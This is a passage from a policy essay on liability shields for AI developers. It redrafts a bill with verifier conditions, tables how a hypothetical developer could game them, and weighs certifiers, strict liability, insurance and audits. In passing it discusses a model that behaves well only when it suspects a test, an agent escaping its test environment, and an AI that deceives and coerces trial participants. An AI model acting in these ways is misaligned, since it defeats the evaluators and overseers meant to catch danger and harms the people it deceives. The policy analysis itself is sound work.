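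A shield matters only after somebody has suffered harm, so it would be useless if every disaster ended the protection. A law could instead end the protection only when a disaster contradicts what the developer claimed. Suppose Pellworth claims that P5 cannot give an amateur useful help with a biological weapon, but discloses that it might help skilled hackers, and a verifier accepts that risk. Pellworth would lose the shield if an amateur used P5 to make such a weapon, but keep it if skilled hackers used P5 to cause a disaster. Even without the shield, victims would still have to prove negligence.

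This would reward developers for disclosing risks, but Pellworth might respond by warning about everything and claiming almost nothing. The verifier would have to reject warnings about unacceptable risks, and claims too vague for any event to contradict. Careful developers would also sometimes lose the shield through bad luck.

Protection could also end before a disaster. If an outside tester gets weapon instructions from P5 in March, Pellworth could lose its protection until a verifier approves a revised claim. That would give Pellworth a reason to fix the problem quickly.

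### Where the comparison with trading plans breaks down

Researchers can use share prices to examine thousands of planned sales within months. AI catastrophes are too rare to provide a similar measure. Suppose ten developers operate for five years without a disaster. The chance of that record would be about 61% if each developer had a 1% chance of causing a disaster each year, and still about 22% if each had a 3% chance. The record would give a regulator some evidence, but not nearly enough to tell careful developers from careless ones.

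Regulators would have to rely on more common events, as the offshore oil industry does when it counts gas leaks. A near miss might be an AI agent that escapes its test environment before staff shut it down. But developers find most near misses themselves, and a company that searches harder will report more of them. Punishing companies for high numbers would therefore discourage searching. A regulator could instead have outsiders search a random sample of a developer's records, then check how many of the incidents they found had been reported by the developer. Even an accurate count would be useful only if near misses have similar causes to catastrophes, which nobody has established for AI.

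Repeated outside tests would help too, within limits. If a model passes 3,000 independent tests without a failure, testers can be about 95% confident that it fails less than once in 1,000 tries under the same conditions. They cannot conclude that it fails less than once in ten million, or that it behaves the same way when its inputs don't look like a test. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* finds that current programs, including those of METR and the UK AI Security Institute, focus more directly on whether results generalize than on whether there are enough tests.

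Speed is another difference. Suppose a developer releases four models in seven weeks. If each model needed its own 90-day wait, the first would still be waiting when the fourth was ready. Applying the wait to the test criteria instead would cause much less delay. If the developer filed its criteria on July 1, they could cover every model it released from September 29 onward, as long as it did not loosen them.

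The testing would still take time. The outside review of Google DeepMind's safety case took about four person-months and covered one type of risk. Completing four such reviews in seven weeks would take about ten people working full time. Verifiers could save effort by focusing on what had changed between models, but they would need many more qualified staff to cover several risks and developers.

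Motives also differ, because an executive who games a trading plan keeps the profit, while a developer's savings from a shield go to the company. Fich and colleagues found more opportunism in planned sales when the chief executive had more at stake. Most employees gain little from hiding a danger, so some may be willing to report it, and *Frontier AI Auditing* mentions rewards for whistleblowers as a way to encourage them. But founders and senior staff often own shares, and a large company can spread a decision among so many people that nobody feels responsible. A certification would probably need a personal penalty for lying, which the SEC's version lacks.

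Finally, tightening one route can push bad conduct to another. After the trading-plan reform, planned sales clustered just past the 90-day mark, and some executives may have kept exploiting inside information outside their plans. A developer that finds a liability shield too demanding can give it up and face ordinary negligence claims, which leaves victims no worse off than if there were no shield. An easier legal route to the same protection would be more worrying, such as the one SB 3444 offered to companies that signed agreements with other authorities. A developer might also keep a dangerous model for internal use, where conditions tied to public release would not apply.

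### SB 3444, redrafted

The central clause of SB 3444 asked mainly for two published documents. With the features above, it could read like this in plain words:

A developer is not liable for a critical harm if it did not cause the harm intentionally or recklessly, and if it proves that it met all of these conditions:

1. At least 90 days before release, and before running the tests it relies on, it filed its safety claim, its tests and its thresholds with the state.
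2. It gave the verifier every result of those tests for every version of the model, including versions it abandoned.
3. If it loosened a test or threshold, it waited another 90 days. If the model became materially different from the last one the verifier reviewed, it got a new review. The verifier decides what counts as looser or materially different.
4. Within five business days, it published every change to its criteria, every failed test and every serious incident. It could withhold dangerous details and trade secrets from the public, but not from the verifier.
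5. The state chose a qualified verifier at random and paid it from a fund to which all developers contribute. The verifier had access to the model, records and staff, and ran secret tests of its own. It found in writing that the tests were adequate, that the evidence supported the safety claim and that the remaining risks were acceptable.
6. The executive who approved the release asked the responsible staff about contrary evidence and certified that the verifier had received all of it. An executive who knowingly certifies something false pays a personal penalty.
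7. The developer acted in good faith from the first filing until the harm occurred. It kept its promises about monitoring and did not avoid a test because it feared the result.
8. The harm did not contradict the safety claim, and neither did any earlier incident that the verifier had yet to review.

An agreement with another government does not replace any of these conditions. If a developer uses a model internally before releasing it, the first internal use outside testing counts as the release.

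The 90 days and the five days are only examples, since no evidence yet shows what the right periods for AI would be.

### Pellworth against the new clause

The table takes Pellworth's main moves and asks whether each would still work.

| Pellworth's move | What stops it, if anything | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Set a threshold so high that no model crosses it | The verifier must find the tests adequate | Blocked, if the verifier is competent |
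| See the score, then choose the threshold | Pellworth must file the threshold before the tests | Partly blocked |
| Test five versions and report the one that passes | The verifier receives all the results | Blocked, unless Pellworth hides tests |
| Train P5 on the test questions | The verifier adds secret questions | Mostly blocked |
| Weaken a promise shortly before release | A looser promise starts another 90-day wait | Blocked |
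| Call each small improvement immaterial | The verifier compares the model with the last one it reviewed | Blocked |
| Describe the intended use too narrowly | The verifier judges the remaining risks | Partly blocked |
| Black out embarrassing results | The verifier sees everything | Blocked for the verifier, partly open for the public |
| Shop for a lenient verifier | The state chooses at random | Blocked |
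| Skip a worrying test | The verifier can refuse approval, and skipping it out of fear breaches good faith | Mostly blocked |
| Sign an agreement with another government | The agreement replaces nothing | Blocked |
| Release a model that behaves well only when it suspects a test | Secret tests may help | Largely survives |

The new clause would make Pellworth's last-minute change of plan pointless. In August, Pellworth wanted to cut a month of outside testing to a week so that it could release P5 in September. If it filed the weaker promise on August 15, it could not release P5 with protection until November 13, so running the full month of tests would be quicker.

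Fitting the threshold to the score is harder to stop. If the previous model scored 58% and each new model usually gains about 4 points, Pellworth can guess that P5 will score about 62% and file a threshold of 65% before running the registered test. It could also run a similar test privately first. Filing early only keeps Pellworth from being certain of the result. The verifier would still have to decide whether a model that scored 64% would be safe enough to release.

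Pellworth might also decide that the shield isn't worth the cost of the trial. It expected the trial of whether P5 helps amateurs plan a biological attack to cost $7 million on average, including the possible cost of fixing P5. If the verifier insists on the trial and Pellworth values the shield at $10 million, it will run the trial. If it values the shield at only $5 million, it will skip the trial and face ordinary negligence claims.

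A verifier can also make honest mistakes, such as accepting a poor argument, or a good argument based on records that Pellworth has selected. Choosing verifiers at random prevents Pellworth from shopping for a lenient one, but it doesn't make verifiers more skilled.

A model that recognizes tests is the hardest case. If P5 detects every test, including the verifier's secret ones, and behaves well in them, Pellworth can honestly meet the first seven conditions with a dangerous model. The eighth condition ends Pellworth's protection from liability once P5 does something the safety claim ruled out. For a rare catastrophe, that might first happen in the disaster itself. Victims could then sue, but the condition would come too late to prevent the harm.

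## Should AI developers have such a shield at all?

Even a shield that is hard to game stops injured people from arguing in court that the developer should have done more. Such a shield is worth having only if lawsuits are a poor way to govern AI or the procedure it rewards improves safety more than lawsuits would.

### The case for a shield

Dean Ball, a policy researcher who worked on the US government's AI Action Plan, made the fullest argument for a shield. He was then a fellow at Fathom, the organization behind California's SB 813. He has since joined OpenAI, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*.

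Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, starts from the lack of a settled standard of care. If lawsuits settle the standard, judges and jurors with no particular expertise will write the first rules about whatever went wrong in the first cases. Nearly all US injury claims end in settlement or dismissal, so few will produce a precedent that other developers can follow. Ball also worries that one bad ruling could set American developers back months in their competition with China.

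Ball's main concern is misuse by customers. A negligence claim depends partly on whether the developer could reasonably have foreseen the harm, and people can misuse intelligence for almost anything. US law doesn't make a phone company pay when a swindler uses its lines, and he wants similar treatment for AI developers. He adds that plaintiffs tend to sue whoever has the most money. One of his examples is Manus, an AI agent that a Chinese startup sold with few safeguards. It ran partly on an Anthropic model. If a company had hurt someone by using Manus, Anthropic would have been the easiest target, whatever its share of the blame.

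The comparison with phone companies is weaker than it looks, because an AI developer trains its model to help with some requests and refuse others, while a phone company doesn't decide what callers say. Ball accepts that developers are often best placed to prevent misuse, though he doesn't want juries to define their duty to act. If criminals use AI agents to commit 10,000 frauds in a day, he thinks it makes little sense for the police to chase each one while the developer has almost no such duty.

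Lawsuits are also expensive. Ball cites estimates that victims receive about half of the money awarded in US injury litigation, compared with 85% under a federal program for people injured by vaccines. In the 1980s, makers of vaccines, aircraft and sports equipment struggled to get insurance because their liability was uncertain. Liability can therefore threaten useful products, but the leading AI developers have kept releasing models quickly without a shield. The threat may be greater for developers that let anyone download their models. Ball expects courts to find them careless almost automatically, because a developer can always add more safeguards to a model it keeps on its own servers.

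Liability can also give developers a reason to stay silent about risks. Ball's *Putting Private Governance into Action* describes a developer that discovers a danger no outside researcher has noticed. A disaster is unlikely but would be terrible, and preventing it would be expensive. If the developer publishes the risk, it can no longer argue in court that the harm was unforeseeable. A shield removes this reason for silence only if the developer must disclose the risk to qualify, which SB 3444 did not clearly require.

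### Ball's plan for licensed certifiers

Ball would have private certifiers, not juries, set the standard. A government commission would license several of them, based on their technical ability and independence from the industry. Its members would include officials with AI expertise, such as the director of NIST, and people appointed by Congress and the president. The plan would then work like this:

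1. A developer that wants protection chooses a certifier, which publishes safety and security standards and audits the developer once a year.
2. While it is certified, nobody can sue the developer for injuries or losses caused by other people's misuse of its models.
3. The developer loses this protection if it was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. The certifier can also withdraw the certificate if the developer breaks the standards.
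4. The commission periodically audits and relicenses each certifier. It can revoke the license of a negligent one, such as a certifier that ignored violations.

Developers that dislike the plan can stay out and face ordinary lawsuits. Ball prefers to certify companies instead of models because developers update models often and a company's internal practices matter too. He hopes that competing certifiers will invent better methods, such as automated monitoring by AI agents, faster than a government agency would.

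Suppose a swindler uses a certified model to empty thousands of bank accounts. The victims can sue the swindler but not the developer, unless the developer was at least grossly negligent. If the developer's own agent escapes from a test and steals the same money, the victims can still sue the developer. The plan therefore would not have protected OpenAI from claims over the Hugging Face attack. The boundary is less clear when an honest customer gives an agent an ordinary task and the agent commits a crime, because the developer could argue that the customer set up the agent badly and that this was a kind of misuse.

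Ball's later plan is much narrower than his blog post, which proposed immunity from every tort claim. He also suggests weaker versions, including one in which immunity could end, or shrink to a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care, when property damage exceeds $500 million or deaths exceed some number. SB 3444 did the opposite and protected developers only when the disaster was large enough. Another version would replace immunity with a presumption that covers all tort claims, though some developers might then not bother to join.

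### Would certifiers compete to be lenient?

A certifier needs repeat business from the developers it approves. *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (Weil, 2026) compares this to the position of credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, when companies issuing securities could shop for a favorable rating.

Ball anticipated the problem. If the commission revokes a lenient certifier's license, every developer that used it loses protection, even those that did nothing wrong. This gives developers a reason to avoid a certifier with a bad reputation.

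That reason may be weak. Suppose a lenient certifier saves a developer $5 million a year in safety work, while losing the shield until it finds a new certifier would cost $10 million. If the chance of revocation is 5% a year, the expected loss is only $500,000. The chance would have to exceed 50% before the developer preferred a strict certifier. The threat would be much stronger if revocation also exposed developers to claims over past harm, but Ball's outline doesn't specify whether it would. The commission might also hesitate to punish several innocent companies for one certifier's failure.

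Weil adds that the commission would need enough expertise to check the certifiers' judgments, and a government with that much expertise would need certifiers less. But checking a sample of someone's work, as in the Gujarat back-checks, takes fewer people than doing all of it, so this objection isn't decisive. AI safety is harder to recheck than pollution, though.

In *Three Notes on Dean Ball's 'Private AI Governance'*, Leicht likes the general idea but sees other gaps. A company that believes its next model will transform the world may not care about future lawsuits, so it could leave the scheme when oversight matters most. By then, the government might have let its own expertise decline. It might also exempt models it considers important to national security.

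Leicht's last objection is that the plan works only while developers fear ordinary liability, which discourages lawmakers from fixing the liability system. Ball sees the choice between lawsuits and certification as a market test of the two systems, but that test would measure developers' preferences rather than public safety.

Relying on private certifiers also carries a legal risk. Reason Foundation's *California’s Senate Bill 813 is a novel approach to AI safety*, which is sympathetic to certifiers, compares them with FINRA, the private body that polices US stockbrokers. In 2024 a federal appeals court ruled against FINRA for expelling a brokerage without adequate government oversight. A certifier that only withdraws an optional benefit should face less risk.

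Ball later gave lawsuits a larger role. The *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025* (Ball, 2025), a draft federal bill, calls the tort tradition "better suited than static regulations or licensure" to governing AI, and requires the largest developers to publish safety frameworks. The bill compares lawsuits with fixed rules, not with private certifiers, so it doesn't directly contradict the earlier plan. But it is hard to reconcile with his claim that tort law is ill-suited to governing AI development.

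### Weil's case for more liability

Weil (2024) argues in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* that developers should pay for more of the harm they cause. Weil compares AI risk to pollution, since the developer profits from a release while strangers bear much of the danger. Governments can tax carbon dioxide because they can measure it, but they cannot measure how much risk a model adds. People can often trace harm to a particular AI system after it happens, so Weil would make the developer pay at that point.

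Weil favors strict liability, under which a developer pays for the harm it causes, however careful it was. Negligence law would require only well-established precautions, and nobody has yet found precautions that make very capable AI reliably safe. A developer that must pay regardless has a reason to look for new ones. Ramakrishnan prefers negligence, partly because it gives more weight to the benefits that AI brings to everyone else. Weil replies that governments can subsidize those benefits directly and still hold developers liable for the harm.

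Ordinary damages cannot fully deter a catastrophe that would bankrupt the developer. Weil would therefore add punitive damages, meaning damages beyond the victims' losses, when a smaller accident could easily have been much worse. In his example, an AI system running a drug trial deceives and coerces people into taking part. The drug harms 100 of them, costing each $100,000, or $10 million in total. The jury finds that using this system carried a 0.2% chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, which is an expected harm of $2 billion. Dividing that amount among the victims would give each an extra $20 million.

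The award depends heavily on the 0.2%. If the jury chose 0.02%, punitive damages would fall from $2 billion to $200 million, and evidence from one drug trial could hardly show which figure was right. Weil answers that any policy on AI risk relies on such estimates, and that a jury would at least have seen how the system failed. He acknowledges that current law is also an obstacle. US courts usually require malice or recklessness and are reluctant to allow awards far above the actual loss, and in this example the award would be 200 times the loss.

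In *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, Weil and Arnold (2025) argue that safe harbors are risky because nobody knows how large the dangers are or how well the precautions work. They add that immunity in return for light requirements, such as transparency and outside evaluation, would be historically unusual and would leave companies much less reason to do anything the law did not list. LawAI published these comments, but they represent only the two writers' views.

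A shipping case shows how a shield could keep weak standards in place. *Catastrophic Liability* describes a 1932 ruling in which a US court found that a tugboat owner had failed to take reasonable care because the tug had no working radio receiver, although tugs commonly sailed without one. The court compared the cost of a radio with the value of the lost cargo. If a statute had protected every owner who followed common practice, this owner would have won, and others would have had less reason to buy radios.

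AI safety standards are still at an early stage, and companies that had a shield would have a reason to oppose stricter ones, because these would cost them more without adding legal protection. Ball's certifiers could raise their standards without waiting for new legislation, but they might have to do so against their customers' wishes.

### Where lawsuits fall short

Suppose a developer worth $100 billion has a 0.2% chance of causing a $1 trillion catastrophe. The expected harm is $2 billion, but the developer can lose only what it has, so its own expected loss is $200 million. If it cared only about money, it would refuse to spend $300 million to remove the danger.

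Victims may also be unable to prove causation, because they usually have to show that the harm would probably not have happened without the developer's carelessness. Suppose a careless release raises a terrorist group's chance of building a weapon from 10% to 15%. The release would then account for a third of successful attacks, but any given one would probably have succeeded without it. The victims would therefore lose unless chat records or other evidence showed that the group had needed the model.

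Sometimes a victim has nobody suitable to sue. In a post for the Institute for Law & AI, Weil considers a lab whose actions push competitors to move faster and take less care. If a competitor's model then hurts someone, the victim cannot realistically hold the first lab responsible.

Lawsuits also come late, and the developer may have replaced the model many times before a court reaches a verdict. Weil answers that companies respond to the expectation of liability, so legislators should set clear rules before the harm occurs.

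Companies could game Weil's proposed punitive damages too. In a discussion of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, he concedes that developers might prevent the small accidents that trigger these damages without doing much to prevent catastrophes. He would therefore base the damages partly on how much preventing that kind of accident also reduces the chance of a catastrophe.

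These are good reasons not to rely on lawsuits alone, but they do little to support a shield. A developer that cannot pay, or whose victims cannot prove causation, already escapes much of the cost of its risks, and a shield would let it escape more.

### Options between immunity and full liability

The mildest option is to treat compliance as evidence of care but not proof, as negligence law largely does already. Developers still have a reason to do more when the standard is inadequate. According to Weil, Connecticut's pilot program builds on this approach by letting the state approve up to five certifiers, whose certificates would help companies in court without fully shielding them.

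Good records can help protect a company even without a special statute. *Catastrophic Liability* cites research on the nuclear industry in which judges, lawyers and insurers confirmed that thorough records of safety management can significantly reduce a company's liability. But records alone would not give developers the certainty that Ball wants for them.

Another option is to reduce penalties for companies that find and report their own violations. The US Environmental Protection Agency has done this since 1995. If a company finds a violation through a systematic audit, reports it within 21 days and fixes it promptly, the agency can waive the part of the fine that reflects how serious the violation was. If the company found the violation another way, the agency can cut that part by 75%. Repeat violations and those that caused serious harm do not qualify, and the agency can still recover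 whatever the company saved by breaking the rules.

Discounting fines for self-reported violations rewards looking for problems, but the discount has to be large. Suppose a violation carries a $1 million fine and the regulator has a 10% chance of discovering it unaided. Keeping quiet costs the company $100,000 on average, while reporting the violation for a 75% discount costs $250,000. Unless the law punishes concealment separately, reporting is cheaper only if the remaining share of the fine is smaller than the chance of getting caught. The discount also doesn't affect victims' claims for compensation, so a developer might still fear that its report would help them sue.

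A third possibility is compulsory insurance, with or without a cap on liability. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 combines insurance with a cap for American nuclear operators. Victims get paid quickly, but the cap does nothing to reduce the risk of damage that exceeds it. In the $1 trillion catastrophe example, a $10 billion cap would cut the developer's expected loss from $200 million to $20 million. Weil rejects a cap for AI because engineers know how to make reactors safe, but nobody knows how to make arbitrarily capable AI safe.

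He would instead require insurance and leave the developer fully liable. An insurer loses its own money if it underestimates the danger, but a certifier does not. For example, fire insurers backed the laboratory that became Underwriters Laboratories in 1894 because they needed honest tests of electrical equipment. An insurer that covers several developers might also pay for safety research that no single developer would fund, just as an insurer covering a whole neighborhood gains more from fireproofing than any one homeowner does. The Institute for Law & AI published this comparison.

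Insurance has two serious limits. It covers only harms for which developers are liable, as *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) points out, so a broad shield would leave insurers with little to cover. The largest catastrophes would also bankrupt the insurer, so its premiums would not reflect them. Weil suggests that all leading developers could share the cost of such a disaster, as US reactor owners do, which would give each of them a financial stake in its rivals' safety.

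Insurers would also need better information. According to CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, they cannot see which AI models their customers use or whether the promised safeguards exist. The cyber insurance market took about 20 years to mature.

Mandatory audits could supply some of that information. Illinois will require them from 2028 without granting immunity. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in the US House in July 2026, would make the largest developers hire licensed verifiers that report to federal overseers. Supporters writing in Fortune (2026) point out that Boeing doesn't decide alone whether its planes are ready to fly. Under a mandatory audit without immunity, the developer remains liable and cannot avoid bad news just by declining to hire an auditor. But the developer can still hide evidence, and under these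 proposals it would typically choose and pay the auditor.

Audits work better with insurance than with immunity. The auditor can tell the insurer what the developer is doing, and the insurer has a financial reason to reject a lenient auditor. If lawmakers still want to offer a shield, Ball's version with a damage threshold would do the least harm to safety. It would protect developers from smaller claims over their customers' misuse, which they can only partly control, and leave them liable for the disasters that matter most.
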